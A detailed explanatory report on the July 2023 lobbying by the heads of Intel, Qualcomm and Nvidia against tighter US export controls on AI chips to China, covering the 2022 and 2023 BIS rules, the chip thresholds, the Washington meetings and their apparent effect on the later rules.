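# The July 2023 lobbying by the heads of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia against tighter US chip controls on China

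## What were the chip companies trying to prevent?

On 17 July 2023, the chief executives of Intel (Pat Gelsinger), Qualcomm (Cristiano Amon) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang) met senior Biden administration officials in Washington and asked them not to tighten the limits on chip sales to China. Their trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), published a statement making the same request that morning. The Commerce Department issued stricter rules three months later.

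The chip limits are export controls. Under US law, a company must obtain an export licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical know-how abroad. The licence is the government's permission to supply a particular item to a particular destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which items need a licence and rules on applications. The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS intends to treat those applications. For advanced AI chips going to China, it announced a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded that this licence requirement was in practice a ban.

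### The October 2022 rule and its two thresholds

The ban dates from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 7 October 2022 that first limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China as a whole. Earlier controls had mostly targeted particular buyers, and they had worked badly. In 2015, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, the university kept building leading supercomputers with Xeon chips because shell companies bought them for the military. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which deliberately ties commercial technology to the armed forces, made it even harder to tell harmless customers from military ones. BIS therefore restricted the products themselves, whoever the Chinese customer was. It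 said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect without a prior proposal and invites comments afterwards. The chip provisions took effect on 21 October, two weeks after BIS released the text, and the comment period ran until December. Thea Kendler (2022), the assistant secretary for export administration at BIS, had received more than 100 written questions by the time she briefed the public on the rule.

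The rule required a licence only for chips that met two tests. One was for computing speed. BIS multiplied the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip met the test if the result was at least 4,800. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. For example, 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers both come to 4,800. If a chip could work in several ways, the highest result counted.

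The other test concerned interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The threshold was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting traffic in both directions. This test was meant to keep the rule narrow. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that must constantly pass results to each other, so a fast link is a fair sign that a chip is meant for an AI data centre. A chip with great computing speed but a slow link could just as well be meant for a games console, and CSIS interpreted the test as an attempt to exempt such products.

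Both thresholds closely matched the specifications of Nvidia's A100, the processor that much of the industry then used to train AI models. In its data sheet, Nvidia (2021) listed the chip at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, with a link speed of 600 GB/s. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, about 4 per cent over the first threshold, and the link speed matched the second exactly. BIS very likely chose these figures with the A100 in mind, especially as the Commerce Department had already put the chip under control in late August.

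The rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions, and Nvidia soon had one that missed the second. In early November 2022 it confirmed that it was selling a substitute in China, the A800. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a product guide for server buyers, lists the A800 at 312 trillion operations per second, the same as the A100, so it still scored 4,992 on the first test. According to the guide, the only difference was that the A800's link to other chips ran at 400 GB/s instead of 600. Adding the 64 GB/s of its ordinary connection to the rest of the server brought the total to 464, well under the threshold of 600. Nvidia told Reuters, whose report appears as The Express Tribune's *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022), that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test. That assurance mattered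 because the rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600.

In March 2023 Nvidia confirmed that it had done the same with the H100, the A100's faster successor. The cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the Chinese version, the H800, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Nvidia cut the link speed more than it had for the A100. Engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who trained their models on the H800, wrote in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that its link speed had fallen from 900 to 400 GB/s and that it was also slower at high-precision arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulation than for AI.

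Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters in 2022 that the slower links made the A800 a clear downgrade for a data centre where thousands of chips work together. The DeepSeek engineers' account supports this, but it also shows that they could still train their model with extra engineering work. They gave each server eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost bandwidth. During training they avoided splitting a single layer's calculations across several chips, which needs a great deal of traffic between them, and they scheduled the remaining traffic to run while the chips were computing. By 2023 some officials in Washington were asking whether Nvidia's chips for China went against the spirit of the rule, but nobody seriously disputed that they were legal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described them as lawful designs built around the link-speed limit,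 which BIS later abolished.

Intel joined in late, launching its Gaudi 2 AI processor at a press conference in Beijing on 11 July 2023, six days before the Washington meetings. Anton Shilov reported in *Intel Launches Cut-Down AI Accelerator Gaudi 2 for Chinese Market* that the Chinese version had 21 high-speed links, compared with 24 in the standard one. Each link carries 100 gigabits per second each way, so the standard chip reached 600 GB/s by the BIS method of counting and the Chinese one reached 525 GB/s. Amanda Liang of the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes named the Chinese server makers Inspur, H3C and xFusion as likely sellers of machines with the new processor. Intel was thus starting a business that depended on the link-speed test in the same month that Washington seemed ready to change the rule.

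### What the companies expected by July

The companies had some warning of tighter controls. On 28 June Bloomberg Law's *US Is Planning New AI Chip Export Controls Aimed at Nvidia* (2023) reported that the Commerce Department wanted to revise the October 2022 rule within weeks, partly to deal with the A800. Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, added that the administration was also considering limits on Chinese firms' use of powerful chips in data centres abroad. The October 2022 rule covered shipping chips but not renting them, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent time on an A100 from a cloud provider, as the Georgetown analyst Hanna Dohmen explained to John Xie (2023) in *US Tech Leaders Aim for Fewer Export Curbs on AI Chips*.

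Nvidia responded publicly to the June reports. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, warned that banning sales of its data-centre processors to China would over the long term mean "a permanent loss of opportunities for the US industry", the South China Morning Post reported.

The fullest account of what the three companies feared comes from a New York Times investigation of October 2023, reprinted as Communications Today's *Big chipmakers are lobbying to protect their China business*. Two industry executives described three possible measures to the newspaper:

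- a ban on the AI chips that Nvidia had developed for China;
- limits on sales by Nvidia and Intel to subsidiaries of Inspur Group, a Chinese conglomerate with military ties;
- the loss of Qualcomm's permit to sell 4G mobile chips to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

Only the ban on Nvidia's chips required a change to the thresholds. Limits on Inspur's subsidiaries would have restricted a customer instead. Inspur had sold servers with the A800 from the start and was about to sell them with Gaudi 2, so the limits could have closed an important route to market even for chips that stayed legal. Qualcomm was worried about losing its licence to sell phone chips to Huawei, which no other company had and which the US government could withdraw.

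The evidence is also stronger for one of the three fears than for the other two. Several news organisations had reported in June, citing sources close to the administration, that the A800 was a target. The only evidence about Inspur and the Huawei permit comes from the two unnamed executives, who were describing what the industry thought might happen. Their account is good evidence of the companies' motives but rather weak evidence of what officials had planned.

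Two days before the meetings, Jenny Leonard and Ian King (2023) reported in *Chipmaker CEOs head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China* that the companies feared the controls would spread to other classes of chips. They also reported that the executives thought some new restrictions were coming whatever they said.

### What China was worth to them

The companies' sales in China help explain that wider fear. According to figures reported at the time and cited by Leonard and King, Qualcomm got more than 60 per cent of its revenue from China, Intel about a quarter and Nvidia about a fifth. Qualcomm supplied phone makers there such as Xiaomi. China was Intel's largest market, and TechPowerUp's *Intel Brings Gaudi2 Accelerator to China* (2023) put its share of Intel's 2022 revenue at 27 per cent. The New York Times put the three companies' combined revenue from China at more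 than $50 billion a year.

The usual figures for the whole industry came from the SIA. Reuters quoted them in its report on the July meetings, published by The Business Standard as *Chip companies, top US officials discuss China policy*, which said that China had bought $180 billion of semiconductors in the previous year, "more than a third" of a world total of $555.9 billion. The first figure is for 2022 and the second is for 2021. The SIA's release, reprinted by Design & Reuse as *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 3.2% in 2022 Despite Second-Half Slowdown*, puts sales to China at $180.3 billion in 2022, down 6.3 per cent from 2021. World sales in 2022 were $573.5 billion, according to TechNode's *China accounted for one third of total semiconductor sales in 2022* (2023). China's share was therefore about 31 per cent in 2022, though it had been more than a third in 2021.

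The scope of the figures matters more than the slip. They cover every kind of chip, including memory in phones and laptops, processors in ordinary computers, and simple analog parts in cars and household goods. Analog chips alone brought in $89 billion worldwide in 2022. The October 2022 rule affected almost none of this market, and a ban on the A800 and H800 would also leave almost all of it unaffected.

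When the controls first arrived in 2022, Nvidia said they could affect about $400 million of its sales to China in a quarter, or $1.6 billion over a year. CSIS cites an estimate by Fubon Securities that Nvidia made 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, so Nvidia's figure is a reasonable estimate for the whole market. The trade at stake was therefore roughly 1 per cent of the $180 billion.

The estimate is on the low side for the summer of 2023, because demand was rising fast after the success of ChatGPT. In August the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered up to $5 billion of Nvidia's 800-series chips. Morningstar's *Nvidia: How Tighter U.S. Chip Restrictions May Affect the Business* quoted that figure and suggested that some buyers were stocking up before a ban. Even if all of those orders had fallen within one year, they would have been less than 3 per cent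 of China's chip purchases.

The companies' figures for their share of revenue from China also need care, because only Nvidia's was for the business a ban would have hit directly. Qualcomm's 60 per cent came from phone parts. Hardly any of Intel's quarter can have come from the Chinese version of its Gaudi 2 chip, which it had only just launched. Nvidia's data-centre business, which sells its AI chips, got 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue from China.

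So the full $180 billion was at stake only if the dispute spread beyond AI chips, either because Washington extended its controls to more ordinary products or because Beijing retaliated against American firms in general. Both were plausible in July 2023.

### The moment

China had already begun to retaliate. It had banned some sales by Micron, an American memory-chip maker, and shortly before the meetings it announced limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. The Micron ban was a warning to the other companies that a firm could lose Chinese business even if it sold no AI chips there.

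Relations between the two governments were improving a little. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, had visited Beijing in June, and the administration wanted to build on the trip. According to Leonard and King, the companies saw a chance to persuade officials that new controls would spoil the diplomacy. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, pressed the other way, saying he was "alarmed" that American executives were still asking for weaker controls.

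The companies were also waiting for public money. The CHIPS Act of 2022 included $39 billion in subsidies for US semiconductor manufacturing and a tax credit for new plants worth an estimated $24 billion. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, oversaw the subsidies, and her department also contained BIS, so the companies were asking the same department to pay them faster and restrict them less. A person familiar with the meetings told Reuters that Washington seemed close to tightening the limit on computing speed but had not yet picked a number.

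## What was said in the Washington meetings, and how is it known?

The meetings were private. Two participants, Gelsinger and national security adviser Jake Sullivan, spoke only briefly about them in public later that week. Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who talked to Reuters, Bloomberg and the New York Times.

### Who met whom

The State Department confirmed its own meeting the same day. Its spokesman, Matthew Miller, told reporters that Blinken had talked with chip company chief executives to share his view of supply chains after his trip to Beijing, and to hear "how they see doing business in China". They also discussed China's new limits on gallium and germanium, according to the Reuters report in The Business Standard. The Commerce Department and the White House would not comment on any talks. In more than an hour of questions to White House officials that afternoon, reporters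 asked about a hacking campaign that had affected Raimondo but never about the chip executives, according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023).

Reuters relied on an unnamed source for the other officials. The source listed Raimondo, Sullivan and Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council, which coordinates White House economic policy. The source said not every official was expected to meet every company.

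Two days later, at the Aspen Security Forum, a conference in Colorado, Gelsinger confirmed that he, Huang and Amon had held meetings with Raimondo, Blinken and Sullivan, according to the forum's transcript, *Semiconductors and National Security* (2023). On Friday 21 July, Sullivan told the same conference that he had sat with some of the chip executives "last week", but the meetings had taken place that Monday, so he probably misspoke. The evidence that Brainard took part is weaker, because it comes only from unnamed sources in Reuters reports, including Shepardson's *US commerce chief says China export controls will hit companies' revenue* (2023).

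Gelsinger also denied that the three executives had met Mike Gallagher, after the moderator at Aspen described such a meeting. Leonard and King had reported before the trip that the executives planned to see lawmakers as well as officials. Gelsinger denied only a meeting with all three of them, and left open whether any of them had met lawmakers separately.

### The executives' arguments

The fullest account of the arguments is Bloomberg's *Chip CEOs Urge US to Study Impact of China Curbs* (2023), which appeared four days after the meetings. Its sources, people familiar with the discussions, said the executives had asked the administration to study the effects of the existing limits and to pause before adding new ones. The officials listened and made no commitments. Bloomberg did not say whether its sources worked for the companies or the government, and a company source would have had reason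 to present the arguments favorably.

The New York Times covered the meetings again in October, in the investigation that Communications Today reprinted. Its reporters interviewed two dozen people in government, industry and policy organisations. However, they cited Gelsinger's remarks at Aspen for what the executives told officials in July, so the investigation adds little independent confirmation of what was said.

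Gelsinger's main argument to Sullivan, Blinken and others, according to Bloomberg's sources, was that further limits on Intel's business in China would endanger a central Biden policy, bringing chip production back to the United States. Without Chinese orders, he said, there would be much less need for projects such as Intel's planned $20 billion complex in Ohio. A chip company pays for a plant and its machines long before the plant earns anything, so it needs to be confident of finding enough customers. At Aspen, Gelsinger said Intel would have invested $30 billion in Ohio before it earned "a penny of revenue".

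His public remarks support this part of Bloomberg's account. He told the conference that China took 25 to 30 per cent of semiconductor exports and that, with a market that much smaller, "I need to build less factories". Bloomberg quoted the loss as "20% or 30%". The Aspen Security Forum warns that its automated transcript may contain errors, but the argument is the same with either figure.

A bigger problem is that Gelsinger's calculation assumed Intel would lose the whole Chinese market, and none of the measures the industry expected went nearly that far. The Ohio plans were in danger only if the controls, or Chinese retaliation, spread to Intel's ordinary processors.

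At the time, Intel also needed money from Washington and goodwill in Beijing. On the night of the meetings it submitted its first application for CHIPS Act money, for its site in Arizona, and it planned three more for New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. The transcript is garbled where Gelsinger describes speaking to Raimondo that day, but he seems to have told her that Intel's business plan for the year counted on the money. He had also just been to China. Clarke wrote in *Leading US chip CEOs to lobby to limit Chinese export controls* that Gelsinger was reportedly seeking the Chinese antitrust regulator's approval for Intel's takeover of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli chip manufacturer. Intel had announced the deal more than a year earlier.

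Huang argued that limiting sales of some of Nvidia's chips in China had merely made alternatives more popular. Bloomberg reported this in a single sentence, again citing unnamed sources. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, made the argument more fully and on the record in October, when he told the New York Times that the controls risked "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors". An ecosystem here means the software and expertise that grow up around a chip. A customer that switches to another maker's chips has to adapt its programs to them, and then has less reason to switch back. In 2023 this was mostly a warning about the future, because Nvidia still had nearly all of the Chinese market for AI chips.

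The executives also argued that the existing controls were not working. They said Chinese customers had to buy more chips to do the work of the banned ones, but that this had not slowed them much, and that good software more than made up for weaker hardware. One executive, whom Bloomberg did not name, said the policy had failed to slow China's AI development. Gelsinger, however, told the audience at Aspen that none of the great breakthroughs in AI had come from China and that the United States had already won the race.

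This argument was risky for the companies. If Chinese firms were making up for the A800's slower links by buying more A800s, Nvidia was losing little business under the October 2022 rule and may even have gained some. Officials could also decide that a rule that failed to slow Chinese firms needed to be stricter.

Finally, the executives said that revenue from China paid for American research. Gelsinger made this case at length in public. He showed the Aspen audience an experimental Intel quantum computing chip and said the company could build such things only because it had spent heavily on research for decades. Any policy that reduced access to China, he said, would "simply weaken our position to invest in manufacturing and R&D". His argument is sound but incomplete, because the size of the effect depends on how much revenue the controls would remove, and he gave no estimate for the measures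 under discussion.

Neither Bloomberg nor the New York Times attributed a separate argument to Amon, although Qualcomm relied on China more than Intel or Nvidia did.

### The replies

The administration described its policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies. Gelsinger said he agreed with this approach but did not think the yard was small. More than 1,000 companies were on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations that need a licence to receive listed US goods, and he said many of them had "nothing to do with national security".

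Sullivan replied two days later in the Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Jake Sullivan* (2023). He said the October 2022 rule covered "a very small number of very high end chips", along with chipmaking equipment, and that the vast majority of sales of US-designed chips to China had continued. As an example, he said Intel's chief, Gelsinger, could sit on the same stage and talk about his Chinese revenue because the administration had not restricted it.

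This directly answered the argument about factories and fits the figures for the chip trade. Sullivan also noted that total trade between the two countries had reached a record in 2022, but this was weaker evidence because the figure covers all goods and has little to do with chips. He did not answer Huang's point about alternatives. He said the administration was still considering "very targeted, very specific restrictions" and would consult companies about them.

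Raimondo went further the following week, at a forum that the South China Morning Post identified as an event of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. She said the rules would "deny some revenue to American companies, but we think it's worth it". She also conceded part of Huang's case. According to Shepardson, she said controls should not be so broad that American companies lost sales while China bought the same product elsewhere. On that view, the companies had to show that Chinese buyers could get equally good chips from someone else, not just that the controls would reduce their own revenue.

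Republicans in Congress objected to the lobbying. Gallagher had called for tighter controls before the trip. Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, supported the October 2022 rule but wanted the administration to update it. In the committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* (2023), he said the White House "must put national security ahead of commercial interests". He did not discuss the companies' claim that lost revenue would damage security by weakening American research.

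In a more specific letter to Raimondo on 28 July, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi (2023), the chairman and senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China, wrote that Chinese companies still had legal access to chips that could "efficiently train artificial intelligence models". They asked her to lower the 600 GB/s threshold for interconnect bandwidth far enough to prevent "clever engineering" around it, and to consider Chinese firms' use of cloud services. The lawmakers thus agreed with the executives that Chinese AI developers were coping with the October 2022 rule, but they wanted the rule tightened for that reason, while the executives wanted a pause.

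### The SIA's statement

The SIA published its statement at 10:25 on the morning of the meetings. Reuters quoted its request that the administration "refrain from further restrictions" and described it as a call for a halt. The full text, in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023), is more limited. The SIA asked for a pause until the government had consulted industry and experts more extensively and assessed the impact of both current and potential restrictions. The assessment was to determine whether they were:

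- narrow and clearly defined;
- consistently applied;
- fully coordinated with allies.

These are reasonable things to ask of an export control, and Sullivan and Raimondo both said they wanted narrow rules. But the SIA proposed no deadline for the assessment and did not say who would decide when it was complete. Because the assessment was to cover existing rules as well as new ones, a company could have argued for a long time that it was unfinished, and the pause might have lasted indefinitely.

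The tests also suited some controls better than others. Coordination with allies mattered a great deal for chipmaking tools, since a Dutch or Japanese supplier could replace an American one, but less for advanced AI chips, where Nvidia had no strong foreign rival. Washington was already negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan, and Leonard and King reported that the new rules would reflect those talks. On clarity, the thresholds for AI chips were exact numbers, although the October 2022 rule as a whole was complicated. Consistency could have been awkward for Qualcomm, which had an exclusive licence to supply Huawei.

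The SIA defended access to China as the world's largest commercial market for "commodity semiconductors", the standard chips that the October 2022 rule had mostly left alone. Raimondo used the same word when she said that the controls were not about denying China "commodity technology". The SIA also called on both governments to ease tensions through dialogue, but it did not mention AI. Its statement is easier to understand as a response to the fear of wider controls and of Chinese retaliation, which the SIA did mention, than as a defence of the A800.

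The SIA says it represents 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue, but according to the New York Times investigation, three members, Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, pressed it to issue the statement. Three people familiar with the drafting said no member had spoken out against the statement at the time. Several members later said it had made them uneasy, because the administration had supported the CHIPS Act. That suggests they were worried about offending the government while it was preparing to pay out subsidies, but it does not show that they disagreed with the statement. The SIA declined to comment.

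### Think tanks and Eric Schmidt

The companies also tried to persuade influential people in Washington outside government. In mid-July the three chief executives talked to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, about the drawbacks of chip limits, according to two people briefed on the conversation. Schmidt supported limiting China's access to American-designed chips, served on two Defense Department advisory boards and funded a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. His representatives declined to comment. In September the think tank invited Gelsinger and Huang to speak at its annual conference in Washington, where neither took questions on the restrictions or China.

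Over the summer Huang also met the leaders of the Atlantic Council and of CSIS. The visits to CSIS led to a dispute over Gregory Allen, who directed a research centre there, supported the controls and had written the CSIS paper on the October 2022 rule. Four people told the New York Times that word was spreading in Washington that Nvidia had questioned his research. Nvidia was talking to the think tank's fundraising staff at the time. Several people, including Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, then called CSIS to say they were worried that Nvidia was trying to sideline Allen. Two people familiar with the calls described them to the newspaper.

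Everyone directly involved denied that this had happened. John Hamre, the chief executive of CSIS, assured the callers that companies could not influence personnel decisions. Allen wrote to the newspaper that Hamre had recently promoted him and had "absolutely no intention" of firing him. Teter said Nvidia had never taken issue with Allen's work. Nvidia eventually gave CSIS $65,000, which CSIS said was less than 1 per cent of its annual donations. CSIS also said Nvidia had not behaved "improperly".

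The evidence shows that well-placed people were worried about Nvidia's influence, but not that Nvidia asked CSIS to act against Allen. Nobody in the New York Times account claimed to have heard such a request, and Allen kept his job. Still, the timing was unfortunate, because Nvidia was discussing money with CSIS while Allen, a researcher there, favoured rules that could cost the company billions of dollars.

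The newspaper also reported, citing two people familiar with the companies' activities, that Intel officials had questioned in conversations at the White House whether National Security Council aides understood chip technology. An Intel spokesperson called this "absolutely untrue".

### What lobbying disclosures reveal

US law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to file public reports every quarter. On the standard form, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report*, they give their lobbying income or expenses, the issues they raised and the government bodies they contacted. ProPublica, a news organisation that publishes a database of the filings, notes that filers round the amounts to the nearest $10,000 and that lobbyists need not disclose small sums. Some organisations also include spending that does not belong in the report.

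The descriptions of issues can be very general. One entry in ProPublica's database covers international trade rules, US-China relations, export controls and outbound investment. In the third quarter of 2025, when Nvidia was lobbying much more openly, its topics included "semiconductor trade policy and export control reform" as well as quantum technology, energy and workforce development, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Such a list confirms that a company lobbied on export controls, but not which official heard which argument, or whether the company asked for a pause, a higher threshold or a licence.

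The spending totals are only a little more useful. Intel reported spending $2 million in the third quarter of 2022 on lobbying Congress, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the president's office, according to The Hill's *Chipmakers doubled lobbying spending in CHIPS Act push*. That was roughly double its spending a year earlier, but the figure does not separate lobbying on subsidies from lobbying on China policy.

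Nvidia spent far less: $90,000 in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023, according to figures from OpenSecrets, which tracks corporate lobbying, cited in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025). The increase is consistent with Nvidia beginning to take Washington seriously in the year of the meetings. These figures probably understate Nvidia's effort, because the company had often preferred to work through trade associations, as it did with the SIA in July. The law covers only federal lobbying, so Nvidia did not have to report Huang's talks with think tanks or its donation to CSIS as lobbying.

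## What did the October 2023 rules change, and did the lobbying affect them?

On 17 October 2023, exactly three months after the Washington meetings, BIS released rules that stopped sales of the A800 and H800 to China. The companies failed to prevent the one measure that officials were clearly planning in July. It is harder to tell whether they delayed it or kept other measures out of the rules.

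The package ran to more than 400 pages, according to Rhodium Group's *All In*. One rule rewrote the limits on AI chips and another widened the limits on chipmaking tools. A third added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries to the Entity List.

### The new test

BIS dropped one of the two tests in the October 2022 rule, the one for interconnect bandwidth. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a press release, it did so because of public comments, recent technical developments and its own analysis of the old rule. The text of the new rule is blunter. The Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some chips outside the old limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". (One passage in the rule's preamble says that BIS was keeping the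 interconnect test. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the legal text contains no such test.)

That left computing speed. BIS renamed its measure total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more exactly:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Most of the computation in AI models is of this kind. The formula doubles the figure because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The result is much the same as under the old formula, and the threshold stayed at 4,800.

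Under a single threshold, a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. CSET thought officials probably wanted to lower the threshold to 1,600 but did not want to control discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, which a lower figure alone would have covered. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density. This is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of its logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Newer manufacturing methods fit more computing into the same area, so a high density is a sign of an advanced chip. Designers also can't easily get around a density limit by making chips smaller, because halving a chip halves both its performance and its area, so the density stays the same.

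For data-centre chips going to China, the two measures worked together as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notification |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notification |

Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping a lower-tier chip. The government then had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead or needed a full licence. CSET noted that nobody outside the government knew what standard it would use to decide.

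BIS set looser rules for gaming chips. A chip that was neither designed nor marketed for data centres was exempt if its TPP was below 4,800, and needed only the notification if it was above. BIS presented this as an exemption for consumer products, but the rules for the most powerful gaming chips were stricter than those of October 2022, which hadn't covered them because their links were too slow. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card, now needed a notification.

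### Two worked examples

The A800 has a TPP of 4,992, the same as under the old formula, so it needed a licence as soon as BIS dropped the link test. It would have needed one even if BIS had raised the main threshold a little, because its performance density was also just over the 5.92 threshold. The A800 has the same die as the A100, about 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.0.

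By early December, Nvidia had designed three replacement AI products for China, according to *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023). The most important was the H20. Based on its commonly reported specifications, it performs about 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2,368. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 2.9.

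The H20 is thus far below the limits for a full licence, and it is also just outside the lower tier. At a TPP of 2,400, a density of 1.6 would have been enough to require a notification, but the H20's TPP is 32 points lower. Below 2,400, the lower tier starts at a density of 3.2, and the H20 is under that as well. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China without notifying BIS.

Nvidia achieved this by switching off much of the very large chip it used for the H100. The rule counts the whole area of a logic die, including unused parts, so the switched-off silicon lowered the density. The new rule forced Nvidia to sell China a chip that was much slower at computing, but BIS no longer tested link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s, more than twice the speed of the H800's link.

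### More countries, and Chinese companies abroad

The October 2022 rule covered exports to China and Macau. The October 2023 rule added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because BIS worried that Chinese buyers would obtain chips through them. BIS expected to refuse licences for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and to approve most of the others.

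BIS also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another embargoed country. In CSET's example, BIS would probably refuse a licence to send H100s to Saudi Arabia if the buyer was a subsidiary of Alibaba, but would probably grant one if it was a subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud. According to CSET, BIS had never before used the location of a buyer's headquarters to stop companies getting around its controls.

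Other measures affected Nvidia's Chinese rivals. Chip factories abroad now needed a licence to supply the two newly listed designers. They also had to make further enquiries if a Chinese customer ordered a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. These measures partly addressed Huang's complaint that the controls were making alternatives to Nvidia more popular, because they made some of those alternatives harder to manufacture.

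### Nvidia's filings

In a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090 among the products the rule covered. It warned that the licence requirement might delay new products and force it to move some operations out of the affected countries. But it expected no meaningful effect on its near-term results, "given the strength of demand for our products worldwide".

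The filing contrasts sharply with the tone of the summer's lobbying, but it does not contradict what Nvidia had said, because in June its finance chief, Colette Kress, had warned of a loss over the long term. In October 2023 Nvidia could sell elsewhere any chips it could not sell in China, but it did not say in the filing whether that would last.

The chip rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the limits applied immediately to its data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia disclosed this the next day and listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as affected. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, BIS declined to comment.

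BIS probably wanted to prevent a last rush of deliveries. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the rule took effect. BIS had also written in the rule that long delays let Chinese buyers stockpile. Any goodwill the executives had built up in July did not get Nvidia the 30 days that everyone else had.

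### Did the campaign delay the rules?

In late June 2023, Bloomberg Law reported that the Commerce Department wanted to revise the October 2022 rule within weeks, but the revision came almost 16 weeks later.

The best evidence that the lobbying affected the rules is a New York Times investigation published shortly before they came out. Two people familiar with the process told the newspaper that the campaign had contributed to the delay and narrowed the list of possible changes, according to the reprint in Communications Today. Sarah Weinstein, a Commerce Department spokesperson, did not flatly deny this. She said the department designed the timing and scope of its controls "to have the maximum impact", which does not settle whether lobbying delayed the rules.

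The two sources may well be right that the campaign contributed to the delay, but there were other reasons for one. The rule was still unfinished when the executives arrived in Washington because officials had not yet picked a threshold for computing speed, according to the Reuters report in The Business Standard. BIS then had to settle two new measures and several tiers, answer the public comments and coordinate the chip rule with the one on chipmaking tools. The tool rule depended partly on allies, and the Dutch government's limits on tools took effect only in September. BIS listed discussions with allies among the reasons for its changes.

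Diplomacy may have mattered too. Raimondo visited China at the end of August, and the two governments were preparing for Biden and Xi Jinping to meet in November. New controls just before her trip would have been awkward. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and the effect of diplomacy is hard to separate from that of the lobbying, because the companies were telling officials that new controls would spoil the diplomacy.

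The lobbying probably delayed the administration by some weeks, though nobody has shown how many. Even a few weeks were valuable to Nvidia, because the A800 and H800 stayed legal to export to China until late October and Chinese demand for them was very high.

### Did it narrow them?

The two sources spoke before the rules were published, and the newspaper did not say which changes officials had dropped. One way to test their claim is to check what happened to the three measures industry executives had feared in July.

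All three things the companies feared came true, but only the ban on Nvidia's chips for China was part of the October 2023 rules. The Commerce Department revoked Qualcomm's licence to sell chips to Huawei, along with Intel's, in May 2024, ten months after the meetings. It added six subsidiaries of Inspur to the Entity List in March 2025, twenty months after the meetings and under a different president.

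This could be because the companies persuaded officials to leave Huawei and Inspur for later, or because officials never meant to deal with them in October. The evidence that officials had planned to do so was weak. The Huawei decision also had a more immediate cause, an outcry among Republicans in Congress over a new Huawei laptop with an Intel processor.

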